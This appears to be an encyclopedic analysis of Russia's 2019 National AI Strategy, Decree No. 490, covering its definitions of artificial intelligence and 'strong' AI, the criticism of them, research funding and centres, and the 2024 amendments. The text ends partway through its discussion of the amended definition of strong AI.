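# Russia's 2019 National AI Strategy (Decree No. 490) and its definition of strong AI

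## The 2019 decree and its definition of artificial intelligence

Russia's National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 (the Strategy) is a planning document that sets the state's goals for AI research, software, data, hardware, training and regulation. President Vladimir Putin approved it on 10 October 2019 by signing Decree No. 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The Strategy's glossary of twelve terms begins with artificial intelligence, which it defined as imitating human cognitive functions and achieving results at least comparable with those of human intellectual activity. The Strategy also named "universal (strong)" AI, which could solve various tasks as a person can, as an aim of research. Putin amended the Strategy in February 2024, and a federal law on AI followed in July 2026.

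The decree itself is short. It told the government to amend the national programme "Digital Economy" and approve a federal project on AI within it by 15 December 2019, to report to the president on progress every year, and to set aside money in each federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The government apparently missed the 2019 deadline. *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), the project's official description, is an annex to the minutes of a government commission that met on 27 August 2020, eight months after the deadline.

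### How the Strategy came to be written, and whom it binds

Putin asked for a national AI strategy at the start of 2019. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, reported in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy* (2019) that the instruction followed a 15 January meeting of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a government body. Putin told the government to submit proposals by 25 February "with the participation of Sberbank", the country's largest bank. A further order of 27 February set a 15 June deadline for the strategy itself, according to Bendett's *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15* (2019).

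Accounts differ slightly on who drafted the strategy. In *Sneak Preview* (2019), Bendett wrote that Sberbank drafted it after Putin ordered it in May. Igor Kalyaev, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences who chaired a state council on digital technologies, wrote in *Искусственный интеллект* (2019) that the communications ministry and Sberbank had prepared it together and presented it to Putin on 30 May. On either account, a company that promoted AI in its own industry helped define AI for the state. At a meeting on AI on 30 May, Putin called for new mathematical methods and operating principles for AI, including some "by analogy with the human brain", TASS reported in *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019). The final text came out in October, and TASS's summary in *Putin approves National Strategy for AI until 2030* (2019) highlighted the comparison with human results.

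The Strategy has limited legal force. Paragraph 2 places it under the 2014 federal law on strategic planning. Paragraph 3 makes it the basis for federal and regional state programmes and for the plans of state corporations and companies in which the state holds shares. The paragraph also mentions the AI-related strategic documents of "other organisations", but imposes no duties concerning private firms' products. Paragraph 4 requires officials to take the Strategy into account when they carry out other listed programmes, including "Digital Economy".

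Andrei Neznamov, a lawyer at Sberbank who took part in the drafting, described this arrangement in *Правовые аспекты реализации Национальной стратегии развития искусственного интеллекта до 2030 года* (2019). He classified approaches to AI law by how much they rely on planning documents and how much on directly applicable rules. In his scheme, Russia had joined China and France in relying mainly on plans, while South Korea was the main example of a country that governs AI mostly through statutes on particular kinds of system. Neznamov expected the Strategy to gain influence over time, because its principles (including safety, transparency and technological sovereignty) bind whoever implements it and would shape later legislation.

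The glossary is similarly limited in scope, since paragraph 5 opens with the words "for the purposes of this Strategy". A Moscow shop that advertises an "AI" kettle breaks no rule in it. The definition matters in cases such as a regional ministry reporting the purchase of a thousand such kettles as progress under the Strategy, which would be harder to justify.

### Paragraph 5(a), clause by clause

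Paragraph 5(a) of the decree defines artificial intelligence in two sentences. The first identifies what it is and describes two abilities, and the second lists its components.

The decree defines artificial intelligence as "a set of technological solutions". The last entry in its glossary defines a technological solution as a technology, a computer program, a database or some combination of these, together with information about the most effective ways to use them. This term covers almost anything digital, and the set could also include an instruction manual.

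This set must make it possible "to imitate human cognitive functions". Nowhere in the glossary is there a definition of a cognitive function. Psychologists usually count perception, memory, attention, language and reasoning, but a lawyer who wanted a closed list would find none. The verb does some useful work, though. A machine that imitates a function only has to reproduce it outwardly, so nobody applying the definition needs to settle whether machines think. (The drafters reserved the verb "think" for strong AI, in paragraph 9.)

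The definition then adds, in brackets, "including self-learning and the search for solutions without a preset algorithm", which can be read as a requirement or as an example. If it is a requirement, a system that neither learns nor finds its own solutions is not AI. If it is an example, such a system could still qualify by imitating other cognitive functions.

The grammar suggests that the "including" phrase is an illustration. The next item, 5(b), uses the same Russian word, *включая*, when it describes AI technologies as those based on AI, "including computer vision" and several others, and this clearly doesn't mean that every AI technology must include computer vision. But the definition's purpose supports reading the phrase as a requirement, because otherwise the clause on cognitive functions would cover almost any program that does a job people once did in their heads.

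Paragraph 6, a short history of the field, strengthens the case for a requirement. The strategy dates expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists, to the 1950s and describes machine learning as their replacement. In machine learning, information systems "independently form rules" and find a solution by analysing dependencies in data, without a person first listing the possible solutions. According to the paragraph, this "makes it possible to speak of the emergence of artificial intelligence", which implies that expert systems were a forerunner of AI rather than a form of it.

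Paragraph 6 gives an unusual history of AI. In a slide deck from the same month, *Искусственный интеллект* (2019), O. V. Tarasenko, then a deputy minister of economic development, traced the term "artificial intelligence" to John McCarthy and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, long before machine learning dominated the field. Kalyaev's list of AI milestones starts with a 1957 chess program and includes General Problem Solver, a rule-following program from 1960. Paragraph 6 also fits badly with the second sentence of 5(a), which mentions software "including" that which uses machine learning and so implies that other software can count as AI too. Paragraph 6 is in a descriptive chapter, outside the glossary, so a court or an auditor could use it to interpret 5(a) but would have some trouble treating it as part of the definition.

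The definition also requires that the system's results, when it performs "specific tasks", be "comparable, at a minimum," with the results of human intellectual activity. The words "specific tasks" keep the test narrow, so a program that reads X-rays need not also hold a conversation. The definition does not specify whether the human in the comparison is a beginner, an average adult or the best specialist in the country. It also doesn't say how to measure the results, and speed, cost, accuracy and the gravity of the worst mistake can each lead to a different conclusion about the same system.

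The second sentence of 5(a) includes three groups of components in the set: information and communications infrastructure, software, and "processes and services for processing data and finding solutions". The English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University omits the final words about finding solutions, which appear in the Russian text, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019). Infrastructure is the more consequential item, because its inclusion makes servers and networks part of artificial intelligence and not merely support for it. This is useful for budgeting, since a ministry that buys a data centre for AI work can record the purchase as spending on AI, but it is an odd way to describe a single program. The sentence also leaves open whether every instance of AI must have all of these components or whether the list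 only shows what a set may contain.

### Four systems under the definition

Four familiar systems show where these gaps matter. The expert system is typical of the 1980s, with several hundred if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists, and runs on its own machine. The spam filter is the common kind that developers train on messages people have already marked as spam or not spam. The chatbot is a current general-purpose one.

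| Clause of paragraph 5(a) | Pocket calculator | 1980s expert system | Spam filter | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of technological solutions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imitates human cognitive functions | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-learning and no preset algorithm, if the bracket is a requirement | No | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Results at least comparable with human ones | Yes | Depends on the system | Depends on the measure | On many tasks |
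| Infrastructure, software, processes and services | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

A calculator fits the Strategy's definition of artificial intelligence better than it should. Mental arithmetic is a cognitive function by any ordinary account, and a calculator outperforms everyone at it. One can object that the Strategy refers to "functions" in the plural and that a calculator has no communications infrastructure, but these are weak grounds for excluding it. The bracketed text in the definition is the only convincing ground, and only if it is a requirement. Anyone who reads that text as an illustration has to accept the calculator as AI or find another reason to exclude it.

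Paragraphs 5(a) and 6 conflict over expert systems. An expert system imitates a specialist's reasoning, which is clearly a cognitive function, and a good one could match a specialist within its field. On the illustrative reading, paragraph 5(a) alone would therefore count it as AI, but paragraph 6 treats it as the technology that AI replaced. An expert system arguably even searches for solutions without a predetermined algorithm, as the bracket describes, because its rules are fixed but it chains them together in an order that varies with each case and that no programmer specified in advance. Paragraph 6 probably defeats this argument, since it describes expert systems as setting out "an algorithm of actions" for choosing a solution.

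A spam filter is a plain product of machine learning, and it forms its own rules from examples, as paragraph 6 describes. But the same paragraph also requires that no person has drawn up the possible solutions in advance, and the filter's developers have drawn up two, spam and not spam. The same problem arises for any program that sorts things into categories its developers chose. The drafters presumably meant the rules rather than the labels, but they did not write that. It is also doubtful that the filter is "self-learning" if its developers trained it once and then froze it.

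How the filter compares with a person depends on what is measured. It reads a million messages in the time a person needs for a few, but the mailbox's owner, who knows which newsletters are welcome, may well judge any single message better. Suppose the developers use the same code and method to train a second filter on poor data, and it performs far worse than a person by every measure. Under 5(a), the second filter is not AI, though the first may be.

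The chatbot is the closest to a clear case, but two points remain open. First, it learns mostly during training, before anyone uses it. Training sets its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and afterwards the chatbot runs a fixed procedure on them. This counts as "the search for solutions without a preset algorithm" only if "algorithm" means rules for the task that a person wrote, which is a sensible reading and agrees with paragraph 6. Second, a chatbot may draft a contract as well as a junior lawyer and then fail at something a child would get right. The phrase "specific tasks" does not settle whether success at one task is enough, or whether the chatbot counts as AI only for the tasks it does well.

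### Objections, replies and the step into statute

Neznamov remarked in 2019 that Russian legal scholars had barely studied the regulation of AI. Early criticism of the definition came from scientists and concerned the draft. Bendett reported in September that researchers at the Academy of Sciences had called the draft's definition of artificial intelligence incorrect. Kalyaev explained what was wrong with it.

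The draft that Kalyaev quoted defined AI as technical and software solutions whose result is analogous or superior to that of human intellectual activity, and which solve applied tasks "on the basis of big data" using computer vision, speech recognition and a few other listed technologies. Kalyaev asked by what criteria anyone could establish that a result was analogous or superior. Washing clothes takes some thought as well as effort, he argued, and a washing machine does it at least as well as a person, so a washing machine would have artificial intelligence. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not, because it used no big data and needed only the position of the pieces on the board.

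Kalyaev expected some readers to dismiss this as quibbling, but he argued that the draft's targets depended on the definition. One target required 10 per cent of large and medium-sized companies and public bodies to use AI by 2024, and 20 per cent by 2030. Officials could easily meet it if washing machines counted as AI. Another target was for software to reach "human level", but Kalyaev noted that people vary too.

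The signed text differs from the draft at several of these points. It omits the phrase about big data, which was Kalyaev's reason for excluding Deep Blue, but paragraph 6 gives another reason to exclude it, because people wrote the program's method of play. The signed text also adds the imitation of cognitive functions. This makes the washing machine a much weaker example, and the calculator is a better one. Neznamov said that the drafters had consulted many experts, but he did not link any change to a particular critic. Kalyaev's main question, about the criteria for comparing a machine's result with a person's, also applies to the signed text.

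Kalyaev instead defined AI as the ability of artificial systems to solve intellectual tasks for which no algorithm exists. A computer can only follow algorithms, so a task stops being intellectual in his sense as soon as a computer can do it. He accepted that nothing now called AI meets this definition, and proposed the term "intelligent computer technologies" for it. His definition is consistent, but a ministry that has to count AI systems and pay for them could not use it, so the loose wording of 5(a) looks reasonable by comparison.

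Another objection is that artificial intelligence should not be defined by comparison with people. The beginnings of this argument are in Tarasenko's slides, which distinguish the English word "intelligence" from "intellect" and give it a meaning closer to the ability to act reasonably. The Russian word *интеллект* is more closely tied to the human mind, and the drafters kept that connection in two parts of the definition, the references to cognitive functions and to the results of intellectual activity. Many useful systems do things that no person does, such as forecasting the load on a power grid second by second from thousands of sensors, so there is no human result to compare with theirs. Kalyaev, however, thought a definition of artificial intelligence should start from natural intelligence, and objected only to a comparison without criteria.

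The human comparison also makes quality part of the definition of AI, as the pair of spam filters showed. This makes some sense in a plan for promoting technology, because a state has little reason to subsidise systems that work badly. But it would do harm in a law meant to protect people, since a diagnostic program that misses tumours any radiologist would see could fall outside the law because of its faults. The wording of 5(a) reduces the problem a little, because the set of solutions only has to make comparable results possible. An occasional failure therefore does not disqualify a system, but the wording does not help one that fails most of the time.

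Neznamov's article is the closest thing to a reply from the drafters' side. He stressed that the term was defined this way solely for the purposes of the Strategy and "was not conceived as universal". This was a fair answer to most of the objections in December 2019, but it stopped being one about four months later. A planning document can use a vague definition because the officials who apply it can agree among themselves what to count.

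By 7 February 2020, State Duma members Alexander Zhukov and Irina Belykh had a bill before parliament to create a special legal regime for AI in Moscow, according to Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020). The bill became Federal Law No. 123-FZ of 24 April 2020, and the regime was to run for five years from 1 July 2020. According to the law firm Lidings in *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow*, the purpose was to find out how AI technologies work and which parts of the economy need them before deciding on wider changes to the law.

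The definition of AI in this law is almost identical to the Strategy's. In the English version given in Clifford Chance's *Russia's New Law Encourages Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies in Moscow* (2020), AI is again "a set of technological solutions" that imitates human cognitive function and yields results "at least comparable" with human ones. The bracketed phrase is also kept, but it mentions "decision-making with no predefined algorithm" where the Strategy has a search for solutions. This difference is most likely the translator's, because the Russian word *решение* means both "solution" and "decision". Maxim Ali, a technology lawyer, listed the definitions first among the law's results in *Maxim Ali has commented on an experimental law for artificial intelligence*, because they were now part of federal law. He also called it a framework law that left many of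 the rules to the Moscow government. This limited the damage a vague definition could do, because city officials could settle in their own by-laws what the statute had left open.

Wording meant for a single plan was thus serving as the legal definition of AI in Moscow, a city of more than twelve million people. The government's concept for regulating AI and robotics, *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), approved on 19 August, also takes its terms from the Strategy, as well as from national standards. It states that Russia had no special legislation adapted to AI, despite the Moscow law. The government does not seem to have regarded the vocabulary as finished, since the concept's general tasks, as summarised in the slides *Правовое регулирование вопросов, связанных с применением технологий искусственного интеллекта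 в Российской Федерации* (2024), include developing and refining terms and definitions for AI.

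## Strong AI in the 2019 text and the research done under it

The AI defined in paragraph 5(a) only has to match people at specific tasks. The Strategy also mentions a more ambitious kind, "universal (strong)" AI, in three places: paragraph 5(c) of the glossary, paragraph 9 in the chapter on the state of the field, and paragraph 30 on basic research. The term "strong AI" was almost forty years old by 2019 and had acquired a second meaning.

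### Searle's strong AI and the later one

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the thesis that a computer running the right program has a mind and understands things as literally as a person does. He accepted "weak AI", the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. To argue against strong AI, he imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person passes out answers that readers outside take for a native speaker's, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program never amounts to understanding, however good the answers are.

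Engineers and futurists later used "strong AI" to mean a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, across many subjects, whether or not it has a mind. An outsider can test for this ability, which in English is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Searle's room would qualify if its rulebook were good enough, though it would never be strong AI in Searle's sense.

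Paragraph 9 of the decree mixes the two meanings. It describes strong AI as able, "like a person, to solve various tasks, think, interact and adapt" to changing conditions. An examiner could check three of these abilities by watching the machine. "Think" either restates the other three or adds Searle's requirement, in which case an examiner could not test whether a machine had met it.

The text gives some support to the stricter reading, since the drafters wrote "imitate" for ordinary AI in 5(a) but not here. But they were more likely listing what people do, with no philosophical position in mind. They also use "weak AI" to mean AI that can solve only highly specialised tasks, which is not Searle's sense of the term.

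### What the provisions ask for

The glossary has no entry for strong AI. The term appears there only inside the definition of prospective AI methods, in paragraph 5(c). These are methods "aimed at creating fundamentally new scientific and technical products", including for the purpose of developing strong AI. A bracket gives examples:

- autonomous solution of various tasks;
- automatic design of physical objects;
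- automatic machine learning, in which software builds and tunes models with little help from a specialist;
- algorithms that work with partly labelled data or with small amounts of it;
- information processing on new types of computing system;
- interpretable data processing, which lets people see how a program reached its result.

The list in brackets ends with "and other methods". One of its examples, solving various tasks autonomously, comes close to strong AI itself. The others are ordinary research topics with many uses unrelated to human-level machines, and because of the word "including", a method can qualify without serving strong AI. A group that writes software for designing breakwaters can therefore truthfully place its work under 5(c).

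Paragraph 9 treats the products of machine learning as an example of weak AI. This was a fair description of nearly everything on the market in 2019, which suits the descriptive chapter it appears in. But the paragraph identifies weak AI partly by how developers build it and strong AI by what it can do, and these two tests no longer separate systems cleanly. A current general-purpose chatbot is a product of machine learning, yet it drafts contracts, translates and writes programs, so it is hard to call highly specialised.

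In the same paragraph, the strategy describes creating strong AI as a complex problem that requires the natural sciences, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. It warns that solving this problem may have negative as well as positive consequences, and attributes the negative ones to "social and technological changes" that accompany AI. That phrase seems to refer more to effects such as job losses than to a machine nobody can control, but it could cover both. No later paragraph sets safety conditions specifically for research on strong AI. The general safety principle in paragraph 19 applies to it, as does paragraph 57, which calls for research to forecast AI's development and its social and ethical effects.

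Under paragraph 30, basic research "must" seek fundamentally new results, including the creation of strong AI, and must also serve the Strategy's other tasks. The paragraph lists three priorities. One is the algorithmic imitation of biological decision-making systems, including collective ones "such as a bee swarm or an anthill". Programmers have long solved planning problems by copying how ants find short routes to food without a leader, but an anthill is an unlikely model for a machine that thinks like a person. The other two priorities, autonomous self-learning with adaptability to new tasks and the autonomous breaking down of complex tasks, fit paragraph 9 better. Grammatically, however, all three belong to the "other tasks", so a strict reader could deny that they are steps towards strong AI.

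Under paragraph 31, the state should continuously support basic research so that Russia leads in creating and using prospective AI methods. Russia could take that lead without building strong AI. The support should come primarily through existing mechanisms, and the paragraph does not set up an institute or programme for it.

### How firm the aim is

The Strategy sets no deadline for strong AI, although it does for other goals. Paragraph 43 required Russian microprocessors to match their foreign counterparts in speed and energy efficiency by 2024, and paragraph 47 calls for eliminating the shortage of AI specialists by 2030. Paragraph 56 orders an implementation plan with performance indicators and lists thirteen paragraphs whose indicators the plan must include, but paragraph 30 is not among them.

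The omission isn't quite conclusive, because the government may add other indicators. Paragraph 33, one of the thirteen, also covers research. Its indicators are the number of Russian AI articles in leading journals and how often others cite them, registered intellectual property, and applied solutions in use. A research programme could do well on all of these without bringing strong AI any closer.

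The drafters had reason not to set a date for strong AI, since nobody in 2019 knew how to build it and any date would have been a guess. They could still have asked for intermediate tests, such as whether one program can learn a dozen different tasks without its developers rebuilding it for each. Paragraph 34 calls for reference test environments for comparing software, but nothing in the strategy connects these with strong AI. Without a date or tests, the aim gives research a direction but commits the government to very little.

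The decree's commitment to strong AI can look firmer in English. The translation by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) renders "universal (strong)" as "artificial general intelligence" in all three paragraphs where it appears, with "strong artificial intelligence" alongside. The Russian text uses neither the abbreviation AGI nor the corresponding Russian phrase, *общий искусственный интеллект*. The choice is defensible, since "universal" expresses breadth and "universal artificial intelligence" would puzzle most English readers. But AGI was already the declared goal of OpenAI and DeepMind, so the translated decree reads as if the Kremlin had adopted their programme. The familiar term also makes it easy to miss that the decree's definition includes the word "think", which most definitions of AGI do not.

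### CSET's criticism and the money that followed

In its commentary on the new Strategy, CSET also found no concrete deadlines, budget or enforcement mechanisms, and called the metrics for judging progress vague. The Strategy put a government commission in charge without naming its leader or member agencies. It listed possible sources of money, from the federal budget to private investors, but CSET could not tell whether anyone had secured the funds. The complaint about deadlines was too broad, since the Strategy set goals for 2024 and 2030, which CSET itself mentioned, but it was correct that strong AI had no concrete deadline.

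The government answered part of this within months. *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Ministry of Economic Development of the Russian Federation, named the ministry as the developer of the federal project on AI. It also described a new subcommittee on AI, co-chaired by the economy minister and the head of Sberbank.

Funding came later and was smaller than planners had wanted. *Искусственно раздутый интеллект* (2020), an article on the IT company Korus Consulting's website, reported that the project's developers had cut its proposed direct budget to 2024 from almost 90 billion rubles to 22.4 billion. Two weeks later the government commission approved the project at 36.6 billion rubles, including 6.9 billion from outside the budget, according to ICT.Moscow's *“Artificial Intelligence” federal project was approved* (2020). *National strategy*, on Russia's national AI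 portal, gives lower figures of 24.1 billion from the budget and 5.1 billion from elsewhere. The totals may cover different things, since the approved total included 6.91 billion from a programme for the electronics industry.

By December 2022, CSET (2022) accepted that later policies had supplied funding and named recipients. Its overview of Russian AI policy cited draft resolutions for 16.5 billion rubles (217 million dollars) of subsidies in 2021–2023. It also summarised a report in which a Russian think tank found the country's AI industry lagging and asked for three to five times as much research funding.

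Only a small share of the money went to research centres, and strong AI was one of several subjects there. The federal project's official description provides for at least six centres a year from 2021 to 2024, including in "strong" AI (the quotation marks are in the original), trusted system software and the ethics of AI. By 2024 the centres together had to produce 90 articles in top-quartile journals, 90 papers at leading conferences and 24 lecture and seminar courses. They also had to maintain six software frameworks, employ at least 30 postgraduates and attract six industrial partners. These targets are specific, which answers CSET's point about vague metrics, but none of them measures how broad a system's abilities are.

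Russian researchers easily met the targets for publications. *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, from the science ministry (Minobrnauki), reports 165 top-quartile articles and 111 papers at leading conferences in 2024, against a planned 90 of each. Russia's h-index in AI reached 78 against a planned 56, which means that 78 Russian papers had at least 78 citations each. These numbers are good evidence of a more productive research community, but they don't measure progress towards strong AI, because a paper on pipeline faults counts as much as one on general reasoning.

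Officials also wanted practical results for businesses. Realnoe Vremya's *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, an interview about the federal project, is headlined "We want to get AI solutions for businesses, not a pile of papers". That aim was reasonable for a ministry of economic development, but it pulled the centres further from basic research.

### The centre for strong AI in industry

The government announced the competition for the centres in July 2021 with 5.4 billion rubles to award, according to Skoltech's *Russian Government Announces Competitive Selection of AI Research Centers* (2021). Thirty-six institutions applied and six won. HSE University, one of the winners, said the grants were up to 1 billion rubles each and the total, including outside money, was 7 billion. ITMO University in St Petersburg was the winner that used the Strategy's term, naming its centre "Strong AI in Industry".

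The centre's definition of strong AI was narrower than the Strategy's from the start. At the launch, ITMO News described strong AI as AI that matches the creative work of a professional, such as a designer, engineer or manager. The key condition for the grant was having an industrial partner, and ITMO had the oil company Gazprom Neft. In *Интеллектуальные технологии цифровой трансформации промышленных производств* (2022), the centre's head, Alexander Boukhanovsky, cited the Strategy for a fuller definition of strong AI as the algorithmic reproduction of higher human cognitive functions in creative tasks, for a wide class of applications. He defined weak AI as handling basic functions such as speech recognition and machine vision.

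This changes the distinction between weak and strong AI. Paragraph 9 distinguishes them by breadth, so a system that does one difficult task brilliantly is still weak. Under Boukhanovsky's definition, a system can qualify as strong largely because the work it takes over is difficult, although he retains some breadth by referring to a wide class of applications.

His article describes systems the centre built and gives the centre's own figures for them. FEDOT.Industrial is a framework for automatic machine learning that builds models from industrial data, mostly sensor readings over time. It speeds up model development 10 to 18 times, and in 75 per cent of cases its models are at least as good as those the best specialists make by hand. GEFEST designs physical structures, such as offshore protective works, by generating many candidates and improving them over successive rounds. A planning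 system for Gazprom Neft schedules up to 60,000 connected operations by up to 500 crews for developing an oil or gas field.

The work looks solid, and the list in 5(c) includes the automatic design and machine learning almost word for word. Under paragraph 9, though, the oilfield planner is weak AI because it solves one kind of problem for one industry. FEDOT.Industrial comes a little closer to general ability because it adapts to new data without a specialist, but only within prediction and fault detection. Boukhanovsky cautiously described the centre's methods as "potentially suitable" for strong AI tasks. Some products have little connection to strong AI beyond the name. For example, the centre's website, ITMO University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence in Industry*, lists a system that generates video interview questions for recruiters.

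### The 2024 session and the third wave of grants

In July 2023 the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, praised the six centres and called for a new framework to advance basic research, Skoltech (2023) reported. On 30 May 2024 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko chaired a government session on the subject. Participants discussed a foresight study, a structured forecast of promising research, which HSE University and Sberbank had carried out since February with more than 50 experts. According to HSE University, the study divided exploratory AI research into ten areas, 37 subareas and 127 tasks, which were to form the basis of a single national research programme. Funding for the first six centres was due to end that year, and new centres would have to go through a new competition.

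One of the ten areas is the closest the Strategy came to producing a research agenda for strong AI. Slides by HSE University (2025) give its title as "Elements of AGI", with the abbreviation in Latin letters, so Russian planners had by then adopted the term that CSET's translators chose in 2019. The area covers reasoning and reflection, lifelong learning, hybrid AI (which combines neural networks with explicit logic), embodiment in robots or simulated worlds, and modelling of the brain and psyche. These topics concern general ability. Lifelong learning, for example, means teaching a system new tasks without making it forget old ones, which adapting to changing conditions requires.

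The second wave of grants went to applied fields such as medicine and transport, and a third followed in 2025. ITMO News reported that seven centres won 676 million rubles each for 2025–2026, a total of about 4.7 billion, for research on "strong, trustworthy, and multi-agent AI". ITMO's centre won again, with a further 340 million from industrial partners. It planned to automate building multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs with their own strategies work together. Its researchers hoped that the agents' collective behaviour would produce versatility, an understanding of context and self-improvement.

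That hope is much closer to paragraph 9 than oilfield planning was. The promised products are more familiar, with one system for oil and gas, one for urban development and one for research in chemistry and clinical medicine. Boukhanovsky said the key objective was to create strong AI technologies "that will help us manufacture specialized AI systems". In the Strategy's terms, strong AI would then be a tool for making weak AI. Skoltech (2025), another winner, named "elements of strong AI" among the programme's main subjects and proposed a library of agents for engineering design tasks, from finding data to checking drawings. It also reported Putin's target for 2030 of at least 450 papers at top-tier conferences, without specifying whether this was a yearly figure or a total.

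The foresight study continued on a larger scale in 2025, with more than 270 researchers from 36 countries. Its final report, *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025), forecasts that progress towards AGI will come from several lines of research converging rather than from a single leap. It forecasts the fastest progress over the next three to five years in agents and continual learning, with brain models and hybrid systems further off. The experts also agreed that the definition of AGI was still shifting, which the report gives as one reason the limits of the field are hard to draw.

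## How the wording changed in 2024 and 2026

In November 2023 Putin announced a new edition of the Strategy, citing the "swift growth in technologies". He wanted broader basic and applied research in generative AI and large language models, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He signed the amendments on 15 February 2024 as Decree No. 124.

Sanctions were the other reason. According to TASS, the amendments ran to about 40 pages and attributed new challenges partly to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries". These challenges included a lack of computing capacity, underdeveloped Russian AI products and a shortage of skilled staff. Large models need a great deal of computing power, which sanctions had made harder to get. In his November speech, Putin had asked the government, an alliance of AI companies and the Academy of Sciences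 to propose how to give Russian researchers access to supercomputers.

Industry again took part in the drafting. Evgeny Osadchuk of Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation that links the government with business, wrote in *Об основных направлениях развития технологий искусственного интеллекта как инструмента научных исследований* (2025) that the organisation's AI working group took an active part in the update during 2023. The group brings together companies, scientists and federal agencies.

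### The revised definition of artificial intelligence

Vladimir Betelin, a member of the Academy of Sciences, quoted the amended definition in *Научные проблемы обеспечения технологического суверенитета в области технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2024). Most of the 2019 wording is unchanged, but the text in brackets and the comparison with humans differ.

| Element | 2019 text | 2024 text, as Betelin quotes it |
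|---|---|---|
| What AI is | "a set of technological solutions" | The same |
| What it imitates | "human cognitive functions" | The same |
| Bracket | Self-learning and the search for solutions without a preset algorithm | Only the search for solutions without a preset algorithm |
| Scope | "specific tasks" | The same |
| Human comparison | Results "comparable, at a minimum," with human ones | Results comparable with human ones "or exceeding them" |

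Alexei Deineko, a lawyer at HSE University, singled out the last change in *Контуры развития информационного законодательства в контексте документов стратегического развития Российской Федерации* (2024). He wrote that the earlier definition did not mention results that exceed human ones. It did not mention them explicitly, but "comparable, at a minimum" already covered them, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster met the test both before and after 2024. The new phrase changes the emphasis but not the range of systems covered. It also returns to something close to the 2019 draft's "analogous or superior". Kalyaev had asked what criteria anyone could use to establish that, and the amended definition gives none.

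The shorter bracket matters more, if Betelin quoted it in full. Without self-learning in the definition, it no longer matters that a spam filter or a chatbot stops learning once its developers have trained it. The definition may still cover a pocket calculator. Betelin's quotation also omits the word "including", which had made it unclear whether the bracket was a requirement or an example. If the decree omits it too, the bracket reads as an explanation of what cognitive functions are, and a calculator doesn't meet the definition. But Betelin may have trimmed the phrase to fit his sentence, so his quotation is weak evidence that the decree dropped the word.

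Betelin also argued that AI in Russian industry and federal agencies had not met the definition between 2019 and 2023, because it had produced no results comparable with or better than those of human intellectual activity. His evidence came mainly from a draft report by a centre under the industry ministry. A camera system for identifying the colours of wires and cables had failed even on the simplest products, and a neural network had failed to compile reports from images of documents. Federal agencies had spent 19.1 billion rubles on AI since 2019, 59 per cent of it on equipment and software, and Betelin found no data in the report on what their research and development had achieved.

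A few failures and a gap in a draft report don't show that nothing worked. But if Betelin was right, the agencies spent 19.1 billion rubles on systems that were not AI under the Strategy, because its definition includes only systems that can match people. Under that definition, an official reporting on a failed AI project could truthfully say that it did not involve AI.

Betelin's medical example shows how much the result of the comparison depends on how it is made. Moscow planned to introduce Aida, a program that suggests diagnoses to doctors, in all adult polyclinics by October 2024. In tests, it had identified the 95 most common diagnoses with 87 per cent accuracy. Betelin applied the remaining 13 per cent to 15 million patient visits a year and got about 2 million wrong diagnoses, almost 30 times the 70,000 medical errors a year that he took from the health ministry.

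The arithmetic is correct, but the two figures measure different things. The 70,000 are cases the ministry counts as medical errors, while the 2 million include every visit on which the program's suggestion would be wrong, whether or not a doctor followed it. A fair comparison would give the same patient records to Aida and to a group of doctors and check both against the diagnoses later confirmed. The doctors might also miss 13 per cent, or only 3. No such test is required by the definition, so the developers and Betelin could both claim that the definition supported them.

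Betelin's own definition drops the comparison with human results. He would define AI technologies as computer modelling of human intellectual activity for particular classes of practical problem, and justify each technology by comparing its cost with that of existing methods. Costs are easier to check than a match with human intellect. He also wanted theoretical proof that the methods are stable, understandable and suited to the task. Few neural networks now in use could meet that requirement, which was partly his intention, since he wanted Russia to replace foreign networks with its own.

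### Models enter the vocabulary

The decree defines AI as a "set of technological solutions", which gives an engineer nothing definite to measure. Decree No. 124 added more specific terms, including "artificial intelligence model" and "large generative models", according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. In ordinary technical usage, a model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question or an X-ray, into an output. It has a definite number of parameters.

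Osadchuk explained the main kinds of large model in footnotes to his account of the updated Strategy:

- large fundamental models have at least one billion parameters and perform many different tasks;
- large language models interpret and create text;
- large generative models interpret and create several kinds of data, such as text, images and video.

These groups overlap, and a single current chatbot that processes photographs and answers in writing can belong to all of them. The amended Strategy supports developing and adapting large fundamental models, including research on new architectures.

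Large fundamental models, the most important systems in the updated Strategy, do not fit well into the older division between weak and strong AI. In the 2019 text, weak AI could solve only highly specialised tasks. A large fundamental model performs many different tasks by definition, so it cannot be weak AI in that sense. Osadchuk did not think it was strong AI either. He called large models powerful tools for specific tasks and strong AI a concept of universal intelligence that remained "an unattainable ideal" for the time being.

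### Strong AI and the agents of 2026

The Strategy now has a separate definition of strong AI, which DataGuidance lists among the 2024 additions. Osadchuk described strong AI as a hypothetical AI able to understand, learn and apply knowledge in the most varied fields "like a person", solve any task a person can, and adapt independently to new conditions. This is his explanation, not the decree's wording, but it shows how someone close to the update understood the term.

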